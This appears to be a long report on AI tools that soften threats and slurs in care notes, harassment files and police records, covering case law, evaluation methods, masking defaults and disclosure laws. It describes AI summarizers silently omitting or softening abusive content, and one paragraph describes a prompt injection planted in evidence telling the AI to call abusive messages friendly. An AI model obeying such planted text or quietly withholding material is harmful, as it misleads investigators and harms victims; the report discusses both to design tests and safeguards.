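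A milder phrase can also be more accurate. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma generated "a disabled individual" for the man and "a wheelchair user" for the woman. The second phrase gives a care worker more information about her needs, and many people would find it more respectful.

When a patient repeats an insult, it is part of what happened to her. Suppose a woman says of her partner, "He said I was crazy and nobody would believe me." An AI scribe that replaced stigmatizing words about mental illness might write, "Her partner said she was experiencing mental health difficulties." This would make his attempt to stop her reporting him sound like concern for her health. The scribe should remove "crazy" if it is the doctor's description of the patient but keep it if it is the partner's, so it has to track who said the word.

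Isaac and Enos want clinicians to record a patient's anger and agitation, partly because these can help to show that a statement was an excited utterance. But the words "angry" and "agitated" can make the patient sound difficult, so a tool might reasonably avoid them. A description such as "Patient was shaking and raised her voice when describing the attack" gives a court the same information with less judgment of her character.

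Quotation marks can also convey doubt. *Patient says she was "attacked"* reads as though the doctor doesn't believe her, although the word is hers. Quoting her whole sentence after a neutral verb such as "stated" mostly avoids this.

Models can make a person sound worse through the details they select as well as the words they choose. BART ended one woman's summary with "Ms Smith continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs." The summary of the matching man's record did not include this sentence. In another pair, T5 described the man as reluctant to accept a cream for a rash, and the woman as "verbally and physically abusive". If that woman later said that a care worker had hit her, an investigator who had read the summary might be less inclined to believe her. Simply deleting the phrase could put the next care worker at risk, so the summary should describe what she did, such as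 slapping away a care worker's hand as the worker applied the cream.

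## Workplace harassment complaints

Employers usually investigate harassment complaints themselves. The human resources (HR) department takes the complaint, someone interviews the people involved, and a manager decides what to do. If the dispute later reaches a court or tribunal, the judge will want to know what the harasser said and how much the employer knew about it. The HR file is often the main evidence of what the employer knew.

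### A slur and an ordinary word

An American employee who sues over a racially hostile workplace has to prove that the conduct was unwelcome, that it was based on race, that it was "severe or pervasive" enough to create an abusive environment, and that the employer is responsible for it. Courts consider how often the conduct happened, how serious it was, whether it was physically threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the employee's work. "Offhand comments" don't normally qualify. Most readers would take "inappropriate comments" to mean much the same thing, so a summary that uses that phrase can make a strong claim look hopeless.

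*Reya Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corporation* (2015), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, concerned two uses of one slur. Boyer-Liberto, a Black cocktail waitress at a Maryland hotel, said that a white manager, Trudi Clubb, screamed at her for carrying a drink through the kitchen, threatened to "get" her and called her a "porch monkey". She said Clubb threatened her and used the slur again the next day. The trial judge ruled that this was neither severe nor pervasive, and three appeal judges agreed. All 15 judges of the appeal court then reheard the case, and 12 joined an opinion that a jury could find the two uses severe enough, even if it treated them as a single incident. They considered the slur about as odious as the n-word and gave weight to Clubb's apparent power to have Boyer-Liberto fired. Clubb denied using the slur, but at that stage the judges had to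 accept Boyer-Liberto's account.

A hotel manager softened the slur in writing without using any software. When Boyer-Liberto complained by phone, the HR director took notes and typed a summary for the hotel's owner that quoted the slur from the second day. A day later, another manager gave Clubb a written notice to be careful that her language could not be "perceived as racist or derogatory". The hotel fired Boyer-Liberto four days after her call. The same ruling protects employees from retaliation if they report even one physically threatening or humiliating incident. If the HR director's summary had been as vague as the notice, the hotel could have argued more easily that it didn't know she had reported anything so serious.

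The decisive word in a harassment complaint may not be offensive in itself. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (2006), two Black superintendents at a poultry plant had lost promotions to white men. The plant manager had called each of them "boy". A lower court held that "boy" could be evidence of bias only with a word such as "black" in front of it. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the meaning can depend on "context, inflection, tone of voice, local custom, and historical usage". It sent the case back without deciding what the manager had meant. The case was about promotions, but harassment investigators face the same problem. A profanity filter would not remove "boy", but a summarizer would be unlikely to quote it, and even a perfect transcript would not record the tone.

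Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as race or sex that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity, or of creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. When tribunals consider the effect, they take account of the complainant's perception, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. The Act doesn't require conduct to be "severe or pervasive", so a British employee can win a claim over less extreme conduct. The exact words still matter because they often provide the link to race or sex, which a paraphrase such as "inappropriate comments" may leave out.

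### From the complaint to the decision letter

Suppose Lucía, who is from Ecuador, works at a hotel, and her supervisor, a Spaniard, tells her on Monday and again on Thursday, "One more complaint about your shifts and you're out, *sudaca*." In this invented example, her employer uses AI at every stage:

| Stage | What the record contains | What the next reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Intake chatbot | "Inappropriate comments by supervisor about shifts" | That the complaint involves ethnicity |
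| AI notes of her interview | "Supervisor made offensive remarks about her background on two occasions" | That he used a slur and threatened her job |
| Investigator's summary | "Supervisor made inappropriate comments" | How serious it was, or that he did it twice |
| Letter to the supervisor | "You are alleged to have communicated inappropriately" | Which conversation he has to answer for |

The chatbot's summary could lead HR to grade the complaint as a minor dispute about shifts and leave it for weeks. The delay would hurt Lucía and could also expose the employer to liability. Under American law, an employer is liable for harassment by a coworker if it knew or should have known about it and failed to act. If the harasser is a supervisor and the harassment leads to a dismissal or similar action, the employer is liable automatically. Otherwise, it can defend itself by showing that it took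 reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. Lucía did use the procedure, and if her original message survives, it will show that she reported a slur and that HR treated it as a scheduling problem. She may struggle to prove what she reported if the chatbot kept only its own summary.

The interview is the best chance to recover the exact words, because the investigator can ask, "What exactly did he say?" The notes then have to preserve the answer. According to Employment Law Worldview, guidance from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service for workplace disputes, does not require notes of an investigation meeting to include every word, but they should accurately capture the key points. That is sensible for most of an hour-long interview. In a harassment complaint, however, the quotation is a key point, and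 a tool that condenses the whole interview evenly may paraphrase or omit it.

A summary can also merge several allegations into one. Lucía has reported a slur, a threat to punish her for complaining, and a repetition of both. If the summary calls these "inappropriate comments", an investigator might ask the supervisor only whether he was rude. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) advises that British employers must investigate every allegation that is reasonably capable of investigation, and may not cut a grievance short because it is too broad or poorly evidenced.

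The manager who decides the case may never have met Lucía. When a British employer dismisses someone for misconduct, a tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, warns that an employer may struggle to show reasonable grounds if the belief came from an AI summary that omitted context or misstated the evidence. This is a legal opinion and not yet a ruling, but it follows naturally from the test. California now requires human oversight of workplace discipline and dismissal, as Employment Law Solicitors' *AI Disciplinary Decisions* (2026) reports, but a manager who reads only the last summary still relies on the software's choice of words.

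### A specific allegation for the accused

The supervisor needs the exact words as much as Lucía does. He might say that she misheard him and that he called her *sudada*, "sweaty", after a shift in the hotel laundry. HR could then ask the colleagues who were there. But if the letter accuses him only of communicating inappropriately, he may never think to give this explanation. That would be unfair to him if the explanation is true, and he would avoid having to defend it if it is false.

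British employment law has required this kind of detail for decades. The Employment Tribunals' *Stuart Lambert v Roof-Maker Ltd* (2026) quotes a 1990 appeal ruling that an accused employee "should know the case to be met" and should hear the important parts of the evidence. Under the current Acas code, a disciplinary letter should contain enough information for the employee to prepare an answer, and employers should normally attach any written evidence. A draft replacement, Acas' *Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures*, keeps both provisions. Tribunals can raise or lower an award by up to 25% if one side unreasonably fails to follow the code.

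Giving an employee a summary of an interview without the transcript isn't always unfair. In *Alom v Financial Conduct Authority*, an employee received an investigation report that summarized a colleague's interview, but he did not receive the transcript. According to Mondaq, the appeal tribunal did not consider his dismissal unfair on this ground. The charges rested entirely on two emails, so the disputed words were already in writing, and the manager who decided the case hadn't seen the transcript either. The ruling would help an employer less in Lucía's case, because the supervisor spoke the words and the interviews are the main evidence of what he said.

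Employers can lose an unfair dismissal case over procedure even when the misconduct is clear. *Misconduct isn't enough* (Martin and Grogan, 2025) describes an Irish manager who admitted sexual harassment but whose dismissal was still unfair, partly because the company offered no appeal and didn't adequately consider the manager's defense. This is why a complainant should want the accused to have a fair hearing. A vague allegation letter could also give a harasser grounds to overturn a deserved dismissal, although the wording of the allegation wasn't the problem in this case.

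### Complaints that AI makes stronger

AI can also distort a complaint before it reaches HR. In April 2026, Rachel Reddick, an American lawyer who investigates workplace complaints, described a polished complaint full of legal terms in a piece for SHRM, a professional body for HR staff. When Reddick interviewed the complainant, key details were unclear and the person withdrew some of the allegations. Reddick adds that complainants may deny that an event in their own complaint happened, which suggests that the AI invented it.

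Complaints written with AI seem to be common, at least in Britain. One in three UK employers with rising numbers of workplace disputes say employees' use of AI to write complaints is a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. That is the employers' explanation, and it doesn't show how many complaints were exaggerated. Someone who writes poorly, or in a second language, may need AI to describe real harassment clearly.

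Reddick separates a complaint's framing (its labels and legal terms) from the allegation (what the person says happened) and the evidence for it. AI can improve the framing without improving the allegation or the evidence. In Lucía's case, "I was subjected to a racially hostile work environment" is framing, while "he called me *sudaca* and said I'd be out" is the allegation. The legal phrase sounds far more serious than "inappropriate comments", but it also omits what he said. If Lucía's chatbot writes the first version and HR's software condenses it, the quotation may never enter the file.

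The law firm BDBF (2026) recommends that employers' grievance policies encourage employees to use their own words. Since October 20, 2026, Australia's Fair Work Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a case document to disclose that use and to confirm that any witness evidence is in the witness's own words, as Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* explains. Employers could reasonably apply the same standard to their own interview notes, since it makes little sense to ask employees for their own words and then let HR software replace them.

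### What HR departments use

Software companies offer investigators tools that summarize evidence, draft interview questions, compare witness statements and detect inconsistencies in testimony, according to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog, which urges public employers to be cautious. A tool that detects inconsistencies could mistake softened wording in the records for a change in the complainant's account. If Lucía describes the same sentence at intake and in her interview, but the intake record mentions comments about shifts and the interview notes mention remarks about her background, the software might flag her for changing her story.

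Professional investigators are also experimenting with AI. At the Association of Workplace Investigators' annual conference in November 2025, three lawyers demonstrated AI for preparing interviews and writing reports, as announced in OIG's *AWI Conference* (2025). The association doesn't appear to have issued formal guidance on AI. Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026) accepts AI for producing an overall investigation plan if a human investigator reviews it, but warns that even customized tools don't understand a company's culture or the people involved. That could matter for a word such as "boy", whose meaning can depend on local custom.

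No one appears to have published a figure for how often AI softens HR records. The rates for news summaries can't be used instead, because they come from different material and different tools. No reported tribunal decision seems to have depended on AI notes of a disciplinary or grievance meeting. One may come soon, since the law firm Howard Kennedy says employment tribunals are seeing more disputes about managers' use of AI.

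### The case against the lone note-taker

The *Lambert* case shows how poor ordinary HR records can be. Stuart Lambert, a service engineer, lost his job over his timesheets. The company had asked a colleague to check his hours, and that colleague reported discrepancies and later took the notes at the disciplinary hearing. The company also recorded the hearing but lost the recording. Lambert never signed the notes and disputed their accuracy. Nobody took notes at his appeal or during a phone call about him that the appeal manager relied on. The judge found the dismissal unfair for other reasons, including the failure to question Lambert's line manager before firing him. Even a mediocre AI transcript would have been better than no notes, and it would not have been written by someone with a reason to defend an earlier report.

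In an Irish case, a worker's account of the incident that led to his dismissal was entirely inconsistent with the version in the employer's minutes, according to the Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Recommendation on dispute under Industrial Relations Act 1969*. Linklaters' *On the record* (2026) acknowledges that a verbatim record arguably prevents disputes about what people said, and saves someone from having to take notes. An investigator who isn't typing can also pay more attention to a distressed employee.

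Linklaters suggests that employers might exclude formal HR meetings from AI transcription, partly because they may have to disclose the transcripts in later litigation and because tools may be left running after a meeting ends. Something similar happened without AI at an English hospital trust, where an employee's phone kept recording while the panel at her disciplinary hearing talked privately during breaks. In *Ms S Akande v Barking Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2024), the Employment Tribunal judge allowed her to use the transcript in her discrimination claim, except for the parts covered by legal privilege.

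An employer has an interest in avoiding such evidence, but a complainant may need it. Linklaters' advice is reasonable for chatter after a meeting, when nobody expects a record. It is less convincing for the meeting itself, where "inappropriate comments" would be just as damaging if a human note-taker recorded them.

An audio recording would meet much of the need for a record without an AI transcript. MP Legal's *Is there a place for AI within the disciplinary procedure?* points out that staff can waste hours correcting a bad transcript when they could have kept the recording and consulted it if a dispute arose. Loughborough University's *Note-taking guidelines* already offer employees a choice between a digital recording and brief notes at the first formal stage of a grievance. A recording also protects the employer from altered transcripts. Tse (2026), in *Aggressive behaviour, fake evidence*,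 reports an Australian case in which a worker relied on transcripts that the commissioner found had been "changed to suit" the worker's version of events.

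## Testing for softened records and choosing default settings

A police department choosing between transcription tools usually compares their word error rates, which can look excellent even when a tool has lost a death threat. Suppose a woman tells an officer that her ex-partner said, "If you tell anyone I will kill you," and the software transcribes "kill" as "call." One of the eight words is wrong, so the error rate for that sentence is 12.5%. If the rest of her 4,000-word interview is correct, the error rate for the whole transcript is 0.025%.

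Now suppose a second tool gets "kill" right but drops all 80 of her "um"s. Its error rate is 2%, which is 80 times the first tool's, although it has kept every word of the threat. A department that chose by error rate would buy the first tool, which recorded a death threat as a promise to phone.

### Why good scores can hide a lost threat

*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports the conclusions of a day-and-a-half workshop in November 2025, where people from British policing, government, universities and industry discussed and tried out language models for police work. One participant said that "95% accuracy sounds good", but that the remaining 5% could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous. The workshop gathered opinions and didn't measure error rates, but the arithmetic above supports this participant's point.

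Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they could do. This is an improvement, but the result depends on the weights. If each missing "um" counts as 1 and the loss of "kill" counts as 50, the tool that wrote "call" has an error score of 50, which is still better than the 80 for the tool that missed 80 "um"s. If the loss of "kill" counts as 100, the tool that wrote "call" has the worse score. Nobody has a principled way to choose between 50 and 100, so it is safer to report serious errors separately, so that good performance on "um" can't offset them.

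The usual scores for summaries have a similar problem. ROUGE, a common one, measures how much of a human-written reference summary the software's version captures. In its simplest form, it counts shared words. Suppose the reference is "He said he would kill her if she told anyone":

| Software's summary | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|
| "He said he would call her if she told anyone" | 9 of 10 |
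| "He threatened to murder her unless she kept quiet" | 3 of 10 |

The first summary omits the threat but scores three times as high. Another score, BERTScore, compares meaning instead of wording, so it should do better with "murder". But Ogbonna and colleagues warn that it can still reduce an error to a measure of similarity, even when the error's seriousness depends on context.

Fact-checking programs miss softening because they check whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. They can catch invented claims but would pass a softened sentence such as "He was verbally aggressive". To catch softening, someone has to check whether each thing the witness said appears in the summary.

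### A test that starts from the recording

A usable test begins with two people listening separately to each recording before they see any AI output. They mark every threat, slur and abusive act, then compare their lists. If they can't agree whether a man said "kill" or "call", the software should mark the word as unclear.

For each marked item, they then check whether five details survive in the software's version:

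- the speaker, or the person who did the act
- the target
- the act, whether he threatened it or carried it out
- any condition he attached
- the exact words of a threat or slur

Calder and colleagues point out that summaries have no agreed right answer, and that two people at the same meeting may disagree about whether anyone discussed a subject. This test avoids much of that difficulty because evaluators can usually agree on whether a summary contains the word "kill".

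They also count anything violent or abusive in the output that has no basis in the recording. Some test recordings should contain no threats, because otherwise a tool that added a threat to every record could score perfectly on preserving threats.

In an invented case, Lucía tells an officer three things about her neighbor. He said, "If you call the police I'll kill you." He called her brother a "fucking *sudaca*". Then he kicked her door. The software's summary is "Neighbor warned her not to call the police and insulted her brother. He kicked her door and pushed her."

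| Marked item | Speaker | Target | Act | Condition | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to kill her | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Slur about her brother | Kept | Kept | n/a | n/a | Lost |
| Kick to her door | Kept | Kept | Kept | n/a | n/a |

The summary keeps 8 of the 11 details (73%), but it omits the killing, and only one of the three items is intact. It also invents a push, which could lead to a charge of assault. The percentage of details kept helps show what a tool tends to drop, but the main results should be the number of items kept whole and the number of inventions. The evaluators should also record whether the software marked each loss, because an officer can look up a word that the software visibly withheld.

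Transcription, translation and summarization each need a separate test. If each stage preserves 95% of threats, and their errors are unrelated, about 86% will survive all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A department that tested only the finished summary would find that about 14% of the threats were missing but wouldn't know which product to replace.

### Choosing the recordings and the people

Testing with more threats makes random errors easier to catch. A tool that randomly softens one threat in ten has about a 12% chance of getting a perfect score on 20 threats, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance on 100. Variety matters even more for errors that aren't random. If a tool always deletes *sudaca*, one recording containing the word will probably expose the fault, but adding recordings without it won't help.

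Workshop participants wanted tests to use real police material, because clean or synthetic data can hide errors. One said that regional accents, emotion, shouting, whispering, background noise and several people talking at once make transcription worse. But using real recordings requires a lawful basis. Ogbonna and colleagues doubt that a distressed victim can always give free and informed consent to the use of her interview, and she could withdraw that consent later. They suggest that police forces share anonymized or synthetic test datasets. Anonymizing a threat for this purpose would mean removing the names but keeping the slurs.

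They also recommend starting live trials with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before moving on to sexual offenses, which limits the harm an early failure can do. But a tool could perform well on shoplifting accounts for months without processing a single conditional death threat, so good results there are weak evidence of how it would perform on domestic abuse cases. A force can address this by running the test on recordings from closed abuse cases before any live use.

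Evaluators should also test whether changing one detail of an account changes the output. They could swap the genders in a transcript, as Rickman did with social care records, or replace one slur with another of similar strength. Rickman avoided records of domestic violence because swapping genders there changes the situation and could justify a difference in tone, but the output should still include "I'll kill you" whether a man or a woman said it.

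Dialect is harder to swap between paired accounts, because testing speech recognition requires recordings by people who speak the dialect, and testing a summarizer requires text that those speakers have written or checked. Calder and colleagues expect tools to misrepresent local terms for people, illegal goods and activities, so the paired accounts should include some slang.

Prosecutors and defense lawyers are well placed to judge which losses would change a case. Ogbonna and colleagues also want evaluators from outside law enforcement and from affected communities, such as survivors of gender-based violence. One worry raised at the workshop was "potential sabotage by evaluators protecting their jobs". A company's own staff have the opposite incentive, to score their product too favorably, which is another reason to use outside evaluators.

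Workshop participants agreed that human experts should be the benchmark. The experts should be tested too, because interpreters, clerks and police officers all soften what people say. If officers' notes preserve 70% of threats and a tool preserves 85%, refusing the tool would make the records worse.

### How much a human reviewer catches

Companies and public bodies usually answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check each draft. Ogbonna and colleagues call human oversight a "fragile safeguard" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Workload and the tool's design also affect oversight. One participant asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?"

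The York experiment, in which 40% of the participants corrected the false "Yeah I know", gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If reviewers caught softened threats at that rate, the number left in the records would be:

Softened threats remaining = threats × share softened × (1 − share caught)

For 1,000 threats and a tool that softens 10% of them, that is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 60. The 40% comes from one short phrase, so the real figure could be much better or worse. The participants could also hear the audio, so an officer who has only the draft and a memory of the interview may do worse, although having been in the room should help.

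A second reviewer would cut the 60 to 36 if the two worked independently. They probably wouldn't, since both would be reading the same fluent sentence.

A police force can measure how often its officers catch softened wording. It could take recordings from closed cases, prepare drafts with 20 sentences deliberately softened, and count how many the officers correct. Officers are likely to miss these errors, unlike the absurd sentences that Axon can plant in its drafts. The exercise should be limited to training, because an error planted in a live case could end up in evidence.

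Time alone is a poor guide. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that a faster workflow may mean officers are accepting drafts uncritically, and that a lack of time savings may mean they are thinking about what they read. That is fair, but a slow workflow can also mean the tool is bad. A force could use the catch rate to find out which explanation is right.

The brief also recommends giving experienced officers priority access, because they know what to look for. This is reasonable for judging whether a summary has missed the point of a case. Experience may help less with hearing the words correctly, since the Philadelphia court reporters' years on the job made no significant difference to their accuracy.

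Changing the output could help more than choosing different reviewers. For summaries of video, participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because readers draw inferences from a story. They also wanted plain descriptions without moral judgments, so a summary should include the time the suspect walked into the room but not describe him as walking in "suspiciously". By that standard, a police summary should include "verbally aggressive" only if a witness used the phrase.

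Bullet points can still soften a record. Someone who reads "14:32, verbal altercation" won't learn of a death threat without checking the recording. "14:32, neighbor: 'I'll kill you'" includes the threat and takes no longer to read. The time stamp also lets an officer play the relevant few seconds instead of the whole interview. Officers should play some randomly chosen passages as well, because the software can't time-stamp a whispered threat it didn't detect.

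### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Many of these tools run on models from a few large developers, which publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule that directly covers abusive evidence. A model should agree to translate, paraphrase, summarize or classify text the user supplies, even if the result contains material it would not normally produce. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so reworking it adds little risk. The model may use only what is in the user's text and may not add disallowed material of its own.

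Another rule that covers softening is that a model asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text should not change anything else about it. Translating "I'll kill you, you fucking *sudaca*" as "I'll kill you, you South American" would break this rule. Summaries are harder to judge because they have to leave things out. OpenAI's honesty rule may apply to them, since it treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying.

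OpenAI also wants its models to sound professional by default and to use profanity only where it is clearly appropriate. These style rules have the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), "Guideline". The rule against unrequested changes is one level higher, so faithfulness should come first if they conflict. But an instruction from the company that built the police product has more authority than either. If that company tells the model to "use professional language throughout", it may unintentionally remove this protection.

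A warning may also fail to reach the officer. In a chat, an OpenAI model can point out a problem with the text. But when its output goes straight into another program and the developer has asked for "just the translation", it should follow the instruction without comment. A police product usually works this way, so its developer should give the model a separate field for doubts and withheld material. OpenAI tells its models to put a refusal in such a field if the output format has one.

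Since GPT-5, OpenAI's models have in most cases given what the company calls a safe completion instead of refusing outright. The model briefly explains why it can't answer fully, then provides as much permissible content as it can, which might be a toned-down version of what the user wanted. This is helpful for someone writing a story, but a police product that displayed only the content would give the officer a milder account of the crime without the explanation.

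The details above come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's list of the main changes does not mention the rule on reworking supplied text.

*Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic requires its model, Claude, either to help as well as it can or to make any shortfall clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude need not give its reasons for declining part of a task, but it must say that it isn't helping with that part. A Claude-based tool that decided to leave two abusive messages out of a summary would therefore have to report that it had left them out.

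Both companies' honesty rules work best against deliberate withholding. If a model writes "he warned her" because it tends to use mild phrasing, it may have nothing to disclose, since nothing marks the sentence as falling short. The rules also describe intended behavior, and only testing can establish what a model does. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds that some of the company's models for specialized uses don't fully fit the document. A police force should therefore ask which model a product uses and whether the published rules apply to it.

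### Masked or verbatim by default

Most people never change a default setting, and an officer may not know that one exists. Choosing a default therefore mostly means deciding what should happen when nobody thinks about the setting.

| Default | Result if nobody changes it | Can a later reader recover the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking unless switched off | Asterisks replace slurs and swear words | Only from the recording, if it survives |
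| Verbatim unless switched off | Some readers see words they would rather not see | Yes, they are in the transcript |
| Tied to the type of record | Statements are verbatim and public captions are masked | Only if someone chose the right type |

Masking profanity is a sensible default for live captions at a school assembly. It also prevents embarrassment when the software transcribes "beach" as "bitch". A verbatim default suits records of abuse better, because anyone can mask a verbatim transcript later, but restoring a masked word requires the recording.

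Tying the setting to the type of record is a possible compromise, but it requires someone to know the type in advance. A police force would lock witness statements, interviews and emergency calls to verbatim, and an employer would do the same for harassment complaints. But a routine staff meeting becomes evidence if a supervisor uses a slur twenty minutes in, when the software has been masking words since the start.

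It is probably best to store every transcript verbatim and let the record type control only what appears on the screen. Choosing the wrong type would then cause some discomfort but no loss of evidence. Products sold specifically for police interviews, asylum claims or harassment complaints shouldn't offer masked storage.

Summaries need their own default setting because a verbatim transcript can still be summarized unfaithfully. By default, a summary should quote every threat and slur, name the speaker and link each quotation to the moment in the recording. For a translated account, it should put the original wording next to the English, so that a Spanish-speaking lawyer can see *sudaca* and object to the translation.

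When a file contains hundreds of threats, a summary can give the number, the dates and a few quotations, with a link to a complete list. The list matters because the software might quote the mildest messages.

Quotation marks create a new risk, since a model can put them around words that nobody said. An ordinary program can check for this by searching the transcript for the exact string and rejecting any quotation that isn't there. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on another model's judgment. It can't detect mistakes in the transcript itself, so readers need the link to the audio to find those.

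### Marks for missing words and notices for missing documents

Labels such as "[racial slur withheld]", "[inaudible]" and "[kill or call?]" show why a word is missing or uncertain, which a row of asterisks doesn't, and each gives the reader a different reason to play the recording. The software should use labels for uncertain words sparingly, because an officer who sees forty question marks on a page will stop checking them. It could mark an uncertain word only where the alternatives would change who did something, what they did or whether they threatened to do it.

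If local law forces a model to leave something out, OpenAI requires the response to state what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. A tool for handling evidence could do the same for everything it withholds, and also link to the original for people entitled to see it.

When a model or filter blocks a whole document, the officer needs a notice such as "This summary leaves out Exhibits 12 and 31 because a violence filter blocked them. Read the originals." The product shouldn't rely on the model to write this notice. An ordinary program can count the documents that went in and the ones the summary covers, then stop the user from finishing until someone has dealt with any that are missing.

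Evidence can also contain instructions to the software. An abuser who expects the police to process his messages with AI could include a line telling it to describe them as friendly. OpenAI wants its models to treat instructions inside quoted text and attached files as information rather than obey them, but Calder and colleagues still count such attacks among the risks of police tools. A test should include a few such messages.

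### Objections to keeping every word

Staff who read abuse all day may find it distressing, and some will have been targets of the same slurs. Masking the record itself would protect them but harm the victim. To protect both, the system can store the unaltered text, show "[racial slur]" on the screen and reveal the word when somebody clicks on it. Investigators, lawyers and interpreters see the full text by default, while a clerk who is checking dates can leave the slurs masked.

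This works only if the mask changes just the on-screen display. When an officer copies a passage from the masked view into a statement, the system should paste the original words. It should also use the original words when it prints the text or sends it to another AI tool. Otherwise, the masked version will become the record without anyone noticing. The masked view should also have a label at the top of the page identifying it as masked.

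A masked view can help when a child may read a record about her own family, but a child's account of sexual abuse is harder to handle. Sexual content involving minors is the only content that OpenAI bans absolutely, even when the user supplied it. OpenAI does allow non-graphic references to abuse within a personal account of harm. But the details that make an account graphic may also establish which offense the abuser committed, so a non-graphic summary could leave out the evidence for the most serious charge.

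The ban is easy to defend, because an exception for supplied text would help people who want to produce such material. Police should therefore expect general-purpose models to refuse to process these interviews or to soften them, and should have trained people transcribe and summarize them. When given one, the tool should stop and display a notice.

Keeping every word can also be unfair to the accused. A slur may turn a court against a defendant even if it has little to do with the charge. Calder and colleagues describe why this matters in England and Wales, where magistrates' courts finish more than 90% of criminal cases. The magistrates or district judge decide both whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. They must disregard any evidence they exclude, but they have already read it and it may still influence them.

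The remedy is to give the people who decide the case a redacted copy, after both sides have had a chance to argue about what it should leave out. A profanity filter removes the words months earlier, before either side can argue about them, and hides them from the defense lawyer as well. The lawyer may need the exact words because they can reveal a joke, a quotation or a condition that makes the charge fail.

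The last objection is that a tool that faithfully translates any threat could help a stalker threaten someone in her own language. OpenAI limits this risk by telling its models to refuse when a user reveals an illegal purpose, but a stalker can avoid mentioning one. Some caution is therefore reasonable when a general-purpose chatbot receives a threat without context. The objection is much weaker for a police or hospital product, because its users need to read threats that other people wrote, and the organization knows who is logged in and which case they are working on.

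## Disclosure, retention and correction rules

California and Utah require police to disclose when software helped write a report, but not whether the software masked swearing or paraphrased quotations. Most other places have no specific rule, so victims and defendants depend on general laws about evidence and personal data.

### Police reports in California and Utah

California's Penal Code section 13663, enacted as Senate Bill 524, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires an AI-assisted police report to name every AI program that helped produce it and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer signs to verify that the facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which recordings it worked from.

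The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect earlier, on May 7, 2025, and asks for less:

| Requirement | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Says that AI was used | Yes | Yes |
| Names the tool | Yes | No |
| Keeps the first AI draft | Yes, as long as the report | No |
| Logs the user and the recordings | Yes | No |
| Officer's signed statement | Reviewed it, and the facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed it for accuracy |
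| Gives the filter setting | No | No |
| Separates quotation from paraphrase | No | No |

Utah's law is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers any "other law enforcement record" made with generative AI, which could include a summary of a witness interview. California's law covers only official reports, and only if the software drafts the narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation.

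California's rule on first drafts is the strongest protection in either law, but a first draft mainly shows what the officer changed. Suppose the software turns Lucía's account of the death threat into "Neighbor was verbally aggressive" and the officer leaves the sentence alone. The first draft and the final report will contain the same error, so only the recording can reveal it. California's log identifies the recording, but section 13663 doesn't specify how long the agency must keep the recording.

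The law also largely excludes transcription tools. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records a police officers' association's complaint that the definition of AI could cover spell-checkers, grammar software and audio transcription programs. The enacted definition excludes these tools unless they also draft the narrative. That is reasonable for a spell-checker, but a transcription program can replace *puta* with asterisks, and an officer who types a report from that transcript doesn't have to mention it.

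A second Utah bill came closer to requiring disclosure of filter settings. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, would have made each police agency publish the "oversight or safeguard" settings in its AI tools. The agency would also have had to say whether it required each setting, left it unused or let employees switch it off. The definition included settings for "content safeguards", which could well cover a profanity filter. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but it died in the House on March 6, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Even if it had passed, a lawyer would have learned only the department's general policy, not that the software had masked a word in Lucía's file.

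Other states are further behind. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that no Wyoming law specifically requires police to disclose AI use in a report or keep the original draft, although three departments there are testing AI. New York lawmakers are still considering rules, and defense attorneys there warn that undisclosed AI could threaten civil rights (Wooten, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

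### What an officer's signature proves

Both laws rely on the officer to catch errors, and with a label, supervisors can at least know which reports to read more carefully. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 experiment in which Ian Adams and colleagues gave 92 experienced police supervisors 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Axon's Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but they did no better than chance at identifying them. Labels would have identified those reports, though not which sentences to distrust.

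Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives the usual wording of the officer's acknowledgment, which calls the report "an accurate representation of my recollection". An officer who remembers Lucía's account as a complaint about an aggressive neighbor could sign this honestly. Departments can change the wording, so a police chief could add "I compared every reported threat with the recording" without a new law.

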